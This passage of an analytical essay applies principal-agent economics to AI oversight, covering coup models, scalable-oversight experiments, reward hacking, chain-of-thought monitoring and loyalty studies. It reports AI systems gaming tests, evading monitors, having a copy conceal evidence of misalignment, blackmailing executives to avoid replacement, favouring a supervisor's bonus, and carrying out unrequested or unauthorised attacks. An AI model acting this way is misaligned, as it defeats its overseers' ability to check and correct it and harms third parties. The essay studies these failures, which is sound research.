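[*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*.

The table uses *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev chose for their own graphs.

| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice | Chance that a loyal army wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup | 80% |
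| 2.19 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Loyalty, just | 69% |
| 2.19 | 4 | 0.09 | −0.06 | Loyalty | 35% |

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always prevent a coup. She can safely have an army of strength 4 against an enemy of strength 4, but she must limit its strength to 2.19 against an enemy of strength 1, even if she would like a stronger army.

Coups occur in the model only when the general knows the enemy's strength and the ruler doesn't. If she is nearly sure that the enemy is strong, she gives the general an army of almost 4. He may then discover that the enemy is weak and stage a coup. If she assumes that the enemy is weak, the army stays loyal but will probably lose if the enemy is strong. The ruler can manage the general's power until he also has better information, which he tends to have because assessing threats is part of his job.

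### Should a ruler fear an able general?

Machiavelli warned that a prince can't trust a mercenary captain who is good at his job, and that a bad one will ruin him anyway. Some political scientists think dictators therefore prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates. In a model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, which McMahon and Slantchev discuss, a ruler may choose a less competent adviser because a competent one is better at noticing when betrayal would be advantageous.

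McMahon and Slantchev disagree, and conclude that a ruler should always hire the ablest general and control him through the resources she gives him. To provide an army of strength 2.19, a general of ability 16 needs 0.137 units of resources, while a general of ability 4 needs 0.548. The two armies are equally strong and equally tempted to rebel, but the less able general's army needs four times the resources. This is the closest thing to a formal defence of Hanson's view that a young monarch should want capable agents.

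The argument assumes that the ruler can see how able the general is and can decide exactly what resources he gets. If an able general can also find his own money or recruits, she can't offset his added strength by cutting his budget. The same would be true if ability made him better at hiding what he knows about the enemy. In either case, Egorov and Sonin's ruler has reason to be wary of an able general.

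Iraq offers a small test of whether rulers tolerate able generals only while they need them. After Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, many of the commanders he had picked from groups close to the regime proved incompetent, so he replaced them with better ones. If he tolerated the better commanders only because of the war, he should have got rid of them when it ended. McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 members of Iraq's 1987–88 high command other than Saddam. After the war, 11 kept their posts, 8 were promoted, 2 retired and 2 died. The fate of the other 4 is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive, or 76 percent.

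This is evidence that one ruler, Saddam, didn't see competence as a reason to dismiss someone, even though he had good reason to fear a coup. But he had also chosen these men for their ties to the regime. The case therefore shows that a ruler may keep able agents who are well rewarded, and is weaker evidence about able agents whose interests are opposed to his.

McMahon and Slantchev cite broader evidence from wars and crises. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli found the same for international crises. The model predicts this pattern because a war shows both the ruler and the general that the threat is serious. But soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to seize the capital, which could also explain the pattern, and nobody has a good direct measure of how far rulers and generals disagree about a threat.

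### From human agents to AI agents

The restraints on human agents depend partly on limits they share with their principals. These limits discourage a general from attempting a coup. He has only one body, which a failed coup puts at risk. He will grow old whether or not he seizes power. He also needs other officers to join him in secret, and any of them may refuse or inform on him.

If the cost *c* in McMahon and Slantchev's model is zero, the enemy's strength no longer affects the general's choice, and he stays loyal only if *s*/(*s* + 1) is no greater than *b*. With *b* at 0.25, the ruler can't safely let the army exceed a third of her guard's strength, however dangerous the enemy is. An AI system that could work through copies of itself, without persuading any humans to join it, might face a much lower cost than a general. That would depend on whether the copies cooperated and whether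 people could punish or delete them after a failed attempt.

The model also assumes that an enemy who defeats the state ruins the general. This is reasonable for a human general facing a foreign invasion, but would be less reasonable for an AI system facing a famine or an epidemic, which threatens people directly but threatens the system only if it still needs people to maintain it.

The gaps in ability between people are also small. A seller who knows nothing about the housing market still understands what a price is, and a child monarch will grow up. Some clients are experts themselves, like the physician-mothers Johnson and Rehavi studied. If an AI system did work that no person could judge, *p* in their formula would be zero, and no informed patient would restrain the advice. The few percent that clients lose to estate agents and obstetricians would then be a poor guide to what people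 would lose to the system. These figures are much better evidence about AI systems whose work many people still understand.

Averages can also hide the outcome people fear most. One commenter under Armstrong's post thought Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano worried that at least one powerful agent would be. The commenter expected more capable agents mainly to widen the range of results, producing bigger successes and worse failures. If one estate agent in a thousand stole the house, the average loss would rise only from 3.7 percent to about 3.8 percent. Most sellers would sensibly keep hiring agents, because each theft would ruin only one household. They would have less reason to if a single theft could take everyone's home.

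## Whether weaker supervisors can check stronger AI systems

The mothers in California who were physicians knew enough medicine to judge their doctors' advice, but people who supervise AI systems will often know less about a task than the system does. These supervisors may still be able to judge the result, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

### When checking is easier than doing

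Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a minute to confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Proofs can also be easier to check than to find. Someone who could never have discovered a proof may be able to confirm that each line follows from the ones before, and if the proof is in a formal language, a simple computer program can check it. The checker can then be far less able than the author, and a wider capability gap doesn't make the check less reliable.

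Software is a harder case. A client can run tests on a program without understanding its code, but the tests only cover situations that somebody thought to include. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 30 pieces of software, the largest an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests that used the same features together, as real users would.

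Programs written by every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. On projects of under 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. On projects of over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs.

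A large gap doesn't prove that an agent gamed the tests, because an agent that can't make the features work together will fail in the same way. In both cases, the client gets a bad program with good test results.

Strategy and advice are even harder to check. If a company follows an AI system's ten-year plan and does badly, the plan may have been poor or market conditions may have been bad, and nobody can rerun the decade with a different plan. Judging the plan in advance requires redoing much of the planning. Long projects are hard to check because, as *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out, monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than doing the work. In the worked example, if verifying effort cost more than 10, the principal would do better to stop checking, pay for success and accept the agent's rent.

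### Games between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win one game in eleven.

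Engels and colleagues then had models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary to see which role benefited more from general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers talk and vote to find a secret killer among them | Helps detection more than deception | 13.5% |
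| Debate | A judge reads two models' arguments and picks the true answer | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps the adversary more | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping its developer | Helps the overseer, hardly the adversary | 9.4% |

The percentages are estimates from fitted lines, and they already include any benefit from having the overseer work through a chain of intermediate models. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

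The overseer's success rate generally falls as the gap in general ability grows, but how fast it falls depends on the game. If overseer and adversary are evenly matched when equally capable, and both gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, the overseer wins 50 percent of the time with no gap, 24 percent at a gap of 200 points, 9 percent at 400 and 1 percent at 800. In the wargame, stronger adversaries did barely better than weaker ones, so the overseer's low success rate there is probably due more to the difficulty of its task than to the gap. In the code game, more capable models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models.

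All of these adversaries had been instructed to play that role, and Engels and colleagues note that many of the hidden faults would be obvious to a person. The experiment is better evidence that the effect of ability on oversight varies by task than it is for any particular success rate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker model judged the solutions. The judge was given either a defence of the solution alone or a defence along with a critic's statement of whether it agreed. Adding the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and made no difference in the other two.

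The difference in problem-solving ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit. In one pairing that benefited, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge 12.5 percent. In one that didn't, they could solve 67.7 and 59 percent. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the result fits the distinction between checking a solution and finding one, since a judge that could solve few of the puzzles could still use a specific objection.

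Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them were likely to know. By design, about half began with a false belief about the subject. Before the debate, 41.3 percent chose the true one of two statements. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 57.6 percent did. When a single model argued for one answer, people did no better than before. Debate helped, but more than four in ten people still chose the wrong statement.

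### Whether abler systems game their supervisors more

An agent that becomes more capable than its supervisor may also get better at gaming whatever the supervisor measures. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations (traffic, epidemic policy, blood sugar control and a video game) using nine flawed proxies for the true goals. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored worse on the true goal. In four of those five, the score dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

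In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Agents with smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car unable to continue its journey. The principal was worse off with the more capable agent, as in Wang and Huang's conjectured capability trap, and a supervisor who had watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning of this behaviour.

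Human approval is a proxy too, and Wen and others found that training on it can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which cites that work, studies the same danger with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solution. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

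As training went on, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. An even weaker judge failed sooner. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic was useful only under a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right.

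Several 2026 studies of coding agents don't show the trend Pan and colleagues found. In *SpecBench*, generally more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86 to 89 percent of the tasks and had no detected exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits 13.9 percent of the time.

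I think much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the proxy rewards. In the traffic simulation, driving sensibly could never earn the highest score, so a better optimiser moved away from it. In *SpecBench*, an honest program passes every visible test, so an agent that can write one has less need for a shortcut. If this is right, more capable agents will game the score less when honest work earns full marks and more when something else scores higher. Gaming should also be common on tasks that an agent can only just do honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) fits that prediction. It focuses on tasks that models solve only some of the time, and nearly every leading model in the study tried to game the score even though the testers had tightened security. Some did so while recognising that they were being tested.

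Training, as well as ability, affects how often a model games its tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that one model's rate of gaming on a separate coding test rose from 4 to 41 percent after further training that included reinforcement learning. It also reports that larger models are more vulnerable, but this is weak evidence about size because the three models compared all had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

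*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published findings on how risks change as models grow. Some risks get worse, some lessen, and many show flat or mixed trends. In one preprint on the Llama 3 models, for example, the share of deception that escaped a lie detector fell from 34 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model, though this drop depended on a very accurate detector.

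Canale found no earlier work that directly measured how much effort developers need to hold a risk at a fixed level as models grow. In a reanalysis of one kind of attack on text classifiers, the computing power needed for defence grew as model size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This is slower than many pessimists would expect, but the result covers one risk in small models, and Canale makes no claim about the most capable systems.

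### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026, cheating on tests had made it hard to measure how capable an AI agent was. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

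The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts. The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

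This is a problem of hidden information. An employer who discovers that an applicant cheated on an exam learns something about his honesty, but still doesn't know how well he can do the job. METR had a harder task because it also had to decide which attempts were cheating.

METR nevertheless found the case somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and METR thought the same monitoring would probably catch more serious tendencies. It added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

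A fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that the AI is behaving better or that it is hiding more. The supervisor can tell which if she knows how reliably her monitoring catches misbehaviour, so she needs separate evidence of that reliability.

OpenAI published some evidence of this kind about its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such tests, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the fuller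 technical report, which records a decline on OpenAI's standard tests of how much the chain of thought reveals. The post predicts that within a year developers will very probably no longer be able to rely on this kind of monitoring.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The two findings have to be read together because a model can receive fewer flags either by misbehaving less or by being harder to monitor. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases. If a new model receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under one that catches only 40 percent. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which suggests that it does misbehave less, though this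 evidence is weaker if those tests depend on the same kind of monitoring. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

How much a supervisor can see also depends on how developers build a system. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes a network's calculations through the same layers several times before the network writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily alarmed that the design made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If these experts are right, supervision could get worse even if the gap in ability doesn't widen. Developers could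 prevent some of this by giving up some efficiency, which would be a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's terms.

### AI systems as supervisors

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so developers use other AI systems to monitor them. OpenAI says it does this whenever customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. A capable monitor can narrow the gap in ability between supervisor and agent. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a Gemini model was better than a much smaller model at distinguishing cheating from honest failure. When the two models attempted the same kind of work themselves, Gemini completed nine out of ten tasks and the smaller model completed two. The study was small, and the models differed in more than ability. A check with two fixed rules did better than either model when the experimenters knew in advance how the cheating worked.

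A monitor is itself an agent, so the person in charge has to judge its work too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* describes how an AI supervisor can have the same trouble as a human one. It doesn't get tired, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, tends to lose information in long texts, and has no known way to interpret another network's internal calculations. The paper also considers the objection that better technology will let AI systems observe one another completely. It replies that if complete observation took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate. This is a position paper with no experiments, but the reply is sound for ordinary work, because a supervisor that followed every step of a project would be redoing much of it.

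The worked example shows roughly how good a monitor must be. Suppose an AI monitor costs 4, always approves honest work, and mistakenly approves some share of shirking. The principal can pay the agent whenever the monitor approves, or only when it approves and the project succeeds. In each case she offers just enough to make the agent work. Without a monitor, she would pay for success and keep 60.

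| Share of shirking the monitor approves | Principal keeps if she pays on approval alone | Principal keeps if she pays on approval and success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 66 |
| 25% | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| 50% | 56 | 62.7 |
| 75% | 36 | 60 |

If the principal can see the result, even a poor monitor is worth having, and she loses little as it gets worse. If she has to rely on the monitor's report alone, her losses grow much faster. Strategy and long-term advice are closer to the second case, because the results arrive late or never become clear. The table also assumes that the monitor's error rate stays the same. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge made more mistakes as the model in training learned what the judge would accept.

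One proposal for supervising a system far beyond human ability is a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculated when this helps. Suppose the strongest system is 400 Elo points above the trusted model, and an overseer would beat an equally able adversary ten times in eleven. Direct oversight succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three models in between, the overall chance falls to 52 percent because there are more steps that can fail. If an overseer would instead beat an equally able adversary only half the time, direct oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time, and adding one intermediate model reduces this to 6 percent.

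Weaker AI judges also don't benefit from debate as reliably as people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the drop may have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse panels. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative in which two stronger models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

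Stronger models can help the judge only if they don't work together against it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge, and chains of overseers have a similar weakness if the intermediate models side with the system they are checking. There is already some reason to take this seriously, since the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

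## Whether training an agent's motives removes the conflict

Supervisors have less misbehavior to catch if the agent already wants what they want. An employer can look for applicants with good motives, but mostly has to accept the motives they arrive with. A developer shapes an AI system's motives in training, can test many copies of it, and can retrain it if it behaves badly. This control over motives is probably the best reason to expect AI agents to be easier to manage than human ones.

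### What a developer can do that an employer can't

One reader of Carlier and Davidson's review argued that people will delegate to AI systems by setting their motives, so that the contract enforces itself. In the worked example, the agent works if success is worth at least 25 to it, so the principal offered a bonus of 25. If training instead makes the agent value the project's success that much, the principal has to cover only the 10 that the work costs, perhaps for computing power, and she keeps 70. She needs no deposit, inspector or court, and she does as well as if she could observe the agent's effort.

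But training has to instil the right motive. Suppose the agent instead learns to value apparent success, which it can fake at a cost of 4. It will fake success, and the real chance of success will stay at 0.4. After paying the same 10, the principal will keep 30. She would have kept 40 by paying an ordinary agent nothing and letting it shirk.

Tests can help her tell the two motives apart. A developer can give 3,000 copies of an AI system a chance to steal, with no copy remembering the other tests, but no employer could test a new treasurer this way. If the system passes 3,000 independent tests, she can be about 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of the same kind. This is much better evidence than a reference from a former employer. However, a widely used system might face ten million such situations, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 would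 produce 1,000 failures. The tests are also weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, and about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Shaping agents' motives can also create conflict between principals. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human delegate's, and that someone who bargains through an agent often gains by sending one who is less eager for a deal. Suppose a buyer and a seller can share a gain of 100. If the buyer's agent will refuse anything under 60, the seller does best to accept 40. If the seller's agent also insists on 60, there is no deal and both get nothing. Each agent has exactly the motives its principal chose, so better training would not have prevented the loss.

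### An objective as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training, is also a contract and will nearly always be incomplete. Their example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

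Most of the reasons why human contracts have gaps have a counterpart in AI.

| Why contracts leave gaps | Counterpart in an AI system's objective |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook harmful side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is expensive | So is designing a fuller objective |
| Courts can't observe or verify some things | Nobody knows how to build some rewards |
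| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle what they left out | Designers leave some decisions to a third party |
| One party stays silent about a gap that benefits it | An advanced system might withhold information to keep its present reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in the objective are routine and largely unavoidable, even for good engineers.

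Like LaCroix, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the conflict between an AI system and its designers to these gaps in the objective. The boat is already in conflict with its designers in this modest sense, even though it has no plan to resist them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards, but they call that part of their analysis more speculative.

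If this is right, calling the motive a contract doesn't remove the need for something outside it. But human contracts also have many gaps, and most jobs still get done without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example from earlier research on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would still walk around the vase.

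A worker takes care not to break a vase, even if her written contract doesn't mention it, because the contract also has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, and she may lose her job, be criticized or feel ashamed. Courts and shared customs fill the gaps in what she and her employer wrote down. They also protect her, since she doesn't have to finish the job if he locks her out.

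Adding a list of these customs to the objective wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, it may be right to break the vase, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict how a community would judge an action in context, and to give weight to that judgement. It is hard to see how fines or exclusion would work on an AI system, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers could imitate guilt by making the system count predicted disapproval as a loss.

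Since 2018, language models have made the prediction much easier. A current model that plans a removal job can usually predict that people don't want their vases broken. But it may still give that preference too little weight when the preference conflicts with another aim.

Economics offers some partial remedies. A principal can sometimes end a conflict with her agent by selling him the whole business, so that he bears every gain and loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for a system that labels photographs on a social network, in which the system is also rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. It would then have more reason to avoid an offensive label. They also draw on Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. If a self-driving car earns large rewards for speed, which is easy to measure, the weaker rewards for considerate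 driving may have no effect, so its designers may do better to reward speed less.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest watching when a system asks for help. People will change more of a badly aligned system's plans, which gives it more reason to avoid consulting them, so a willingness to ask could be a sign of good motives. Both authors acknowledge that a clever system could ask often about decisions on which it already agrees with people. The test would therefore have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often.

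### How AI systems behave when interests conflict

In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran 960 trials in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as shopping assistants. The assistant was supposed to serve its customer but also represented a company, whose values stood in for those a developer instils in training.

In one version the company was Shell, and the instructions described the assistant as deeply committed to Shell's profits. The customer had $50,000 and preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. GPT-4 bought the Porsche every time in seven of the eight conditions, and 77 percent of the time in the other. GPT-3.5 bought it in 62 to 77 percent of trials when Shell would see its explanation, and almost never when Shell would not.

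Phelps and Ranson conclude that training can't remove this kind of conflict, because a developer trains a model on the judgements of a small group (about 40 contractors for GPT-3.5) and then releases it to millions of people with different values. Phelps and Ranson would rely more on transparency and incentives, as societies do with human agents. They are right that no single set of motives will suit every customer. In their other version, a customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy, and both models always chose the comedy. Many people would approve of that choice.

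The difference between the models is harder to interpret as a difference in loyalty. Phelps and Ranson saw a possible safety advantage in how GPT-3.5 responded to who would read its explanation, because it suggests that transparency could influence such a model. But a principal whose agent has the right motives would prefer it to behave the same whoever is watching, so GPT-4's consistency is a problem only because it consistently served Shell.

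The Shell assistant had instructions to care about both sides. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whether a model would take sides because of whom it reported to. They asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut a research programme. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in others to miss it by $30,000. The cut would add $75,000 to income and secure the bonus, but reduce later profits. The models reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor, and all had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value.

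When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1 percent of the budget on average, compared with 4.3 percent for models that reported to the auditor and 3.5 percent for those that reported to the board. This effect did not appear when the investment couldn't change the bonus.

The gap between the chief executive and the auditor is small and could be due to chance, although it is clearer when the auditor and the board are combined. A follow-up with four models gives better evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was his but only 4.2 when it was a colleague's. The models had nothing to gain, but they favoured their supervisor over the company, a familiar failing in human employees too.

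Five of the eight models in the main experiment clearly showed the effect, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. So and Imas chose the models partly to include some that respond strongly and some that don't, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The experiment shows that a conflict can arise even when the written terms have no gap. The models were supposed to consider long-term value, but some gave it less weight when their supervisor's bonus was at stake. Some changes to the instructions reduced the effect, though a general warning about conflicts of interest did not eliminate it.

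Other tests give a model a reason to harm people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced or to protect a goal in its instructions, such as serving American interests. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, makes such choices. They first ranked goals and harms by asking the model, for many pairs, which goal would be worse to lose or which harm would be worse to commit. They then made the model choose between losing a goal and committing a harm.

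Jaipersaud and Creager could explain over half of the variation in choices they had held back from the analysis by adding together the effects of the goal's importance and the harm's severity. A more important goal made the model more likely to choose harm, and a worse harm made it more likely to refuse. For this model at least, the aversion to harm works more like one consideration weighed against others than an absolute rule. If other models are similar, training a system to care more about its task may also make it more willing to hurt people for it, unless the developer strengthens its aversion to harm as well.

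### Whether abler models are less loyal

Anthropic's published risk ratings are mixed evidence on whether training removes the conflict. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new worrying tendencies. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic considers this risk higher than the risk from models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

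The risk from an agent depends on both what it can do and what it tends to do, so a rising rating doesn't necessarily mean that its motives are getting worse. Anthropic's case for Opus 5 refers to both factors. An honest clerk who becomes finance director poses a greater risk to the company even if they stay just as honest. The ratings are also weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because the developer is rating its own products.

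The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided such a test in September 2026. It ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a report by The Next Web, gives the results. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The targets included simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on.)

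Astra completed attacks in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, but a completed attack requires both willingness and ability, so these rates don't show that Astra is nearly five times as disloyal. If both models succeed in 80 percent of the attacks they attempt, Astra tried in 36.5 percent of runs and Sol in 7.9 percent, so Astra was far more willing. But if Sol succeeds in only 10 percent of its attempts while Astra still succeeds in 80 percent, Sol tried in 63 percent of runs and was the more willing of the two. From the completion rates alone, we can infer only that each model was willing at least as often as it completed an attack. Even 29.2 percent is too often for a trustworthy agent, which would hardly ever attack anyone without being asked.

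Jaipersaud and Creager found a similar ambiguity in their own tests. They split the rate of harmful actions into how often the model reaches a decision and how often it then chooses harm. The model did less harm when it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, mostly because it often never reached a decision. A low rate of harm in such a test can therefore be falsely reassuring. If a model reaches a decision in 20 percent of runs and chooses harm in half of those, it does harm in 10 percent of runs. A more capable successor with the same preferences that reaches a decision in 90 percent of runs would do harm in 45 percent.

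Astra looks better on more ordinary work, such as OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better on most tasks and still be more dangerous in the settings where it misbehaves. If an agent betrays its principal half as often but does five times as much damage each time, the principal's expected loss is two and a half times as large.

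Some misbehaviour has also affected people outside the tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran several models on the same cyber security challenge, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions recorded, 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 were by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without some of its safeguards. These counts can't be used to rank the two models, because they may have had different numbers of runs and a single run could include several actions. They do show that a company's models can have a very low rating and still cause serious incidents in unusual conditions.

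According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a further reason not to expect each generation of models to be more loyal than the last. A developer can decline to release such a model, whereas an employer often discovers an employee's faults only after hiring him. But this advantage depends on the developer finding the problem in testing and being willing to give up the sales.

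These comparisons are enough to reject the claim that training has already removed the conflict, but they don't establish a general trend. They cover a few models from a few companies, and each new model differs from the last in its training as well as its ability, so they give no good estimate of how willingness to betray changes with ability alone.

### Whether correction improves too

More capable AI may also make it easier to find and fix bad motives. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception, power seeking or reward hacking, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. The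 agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

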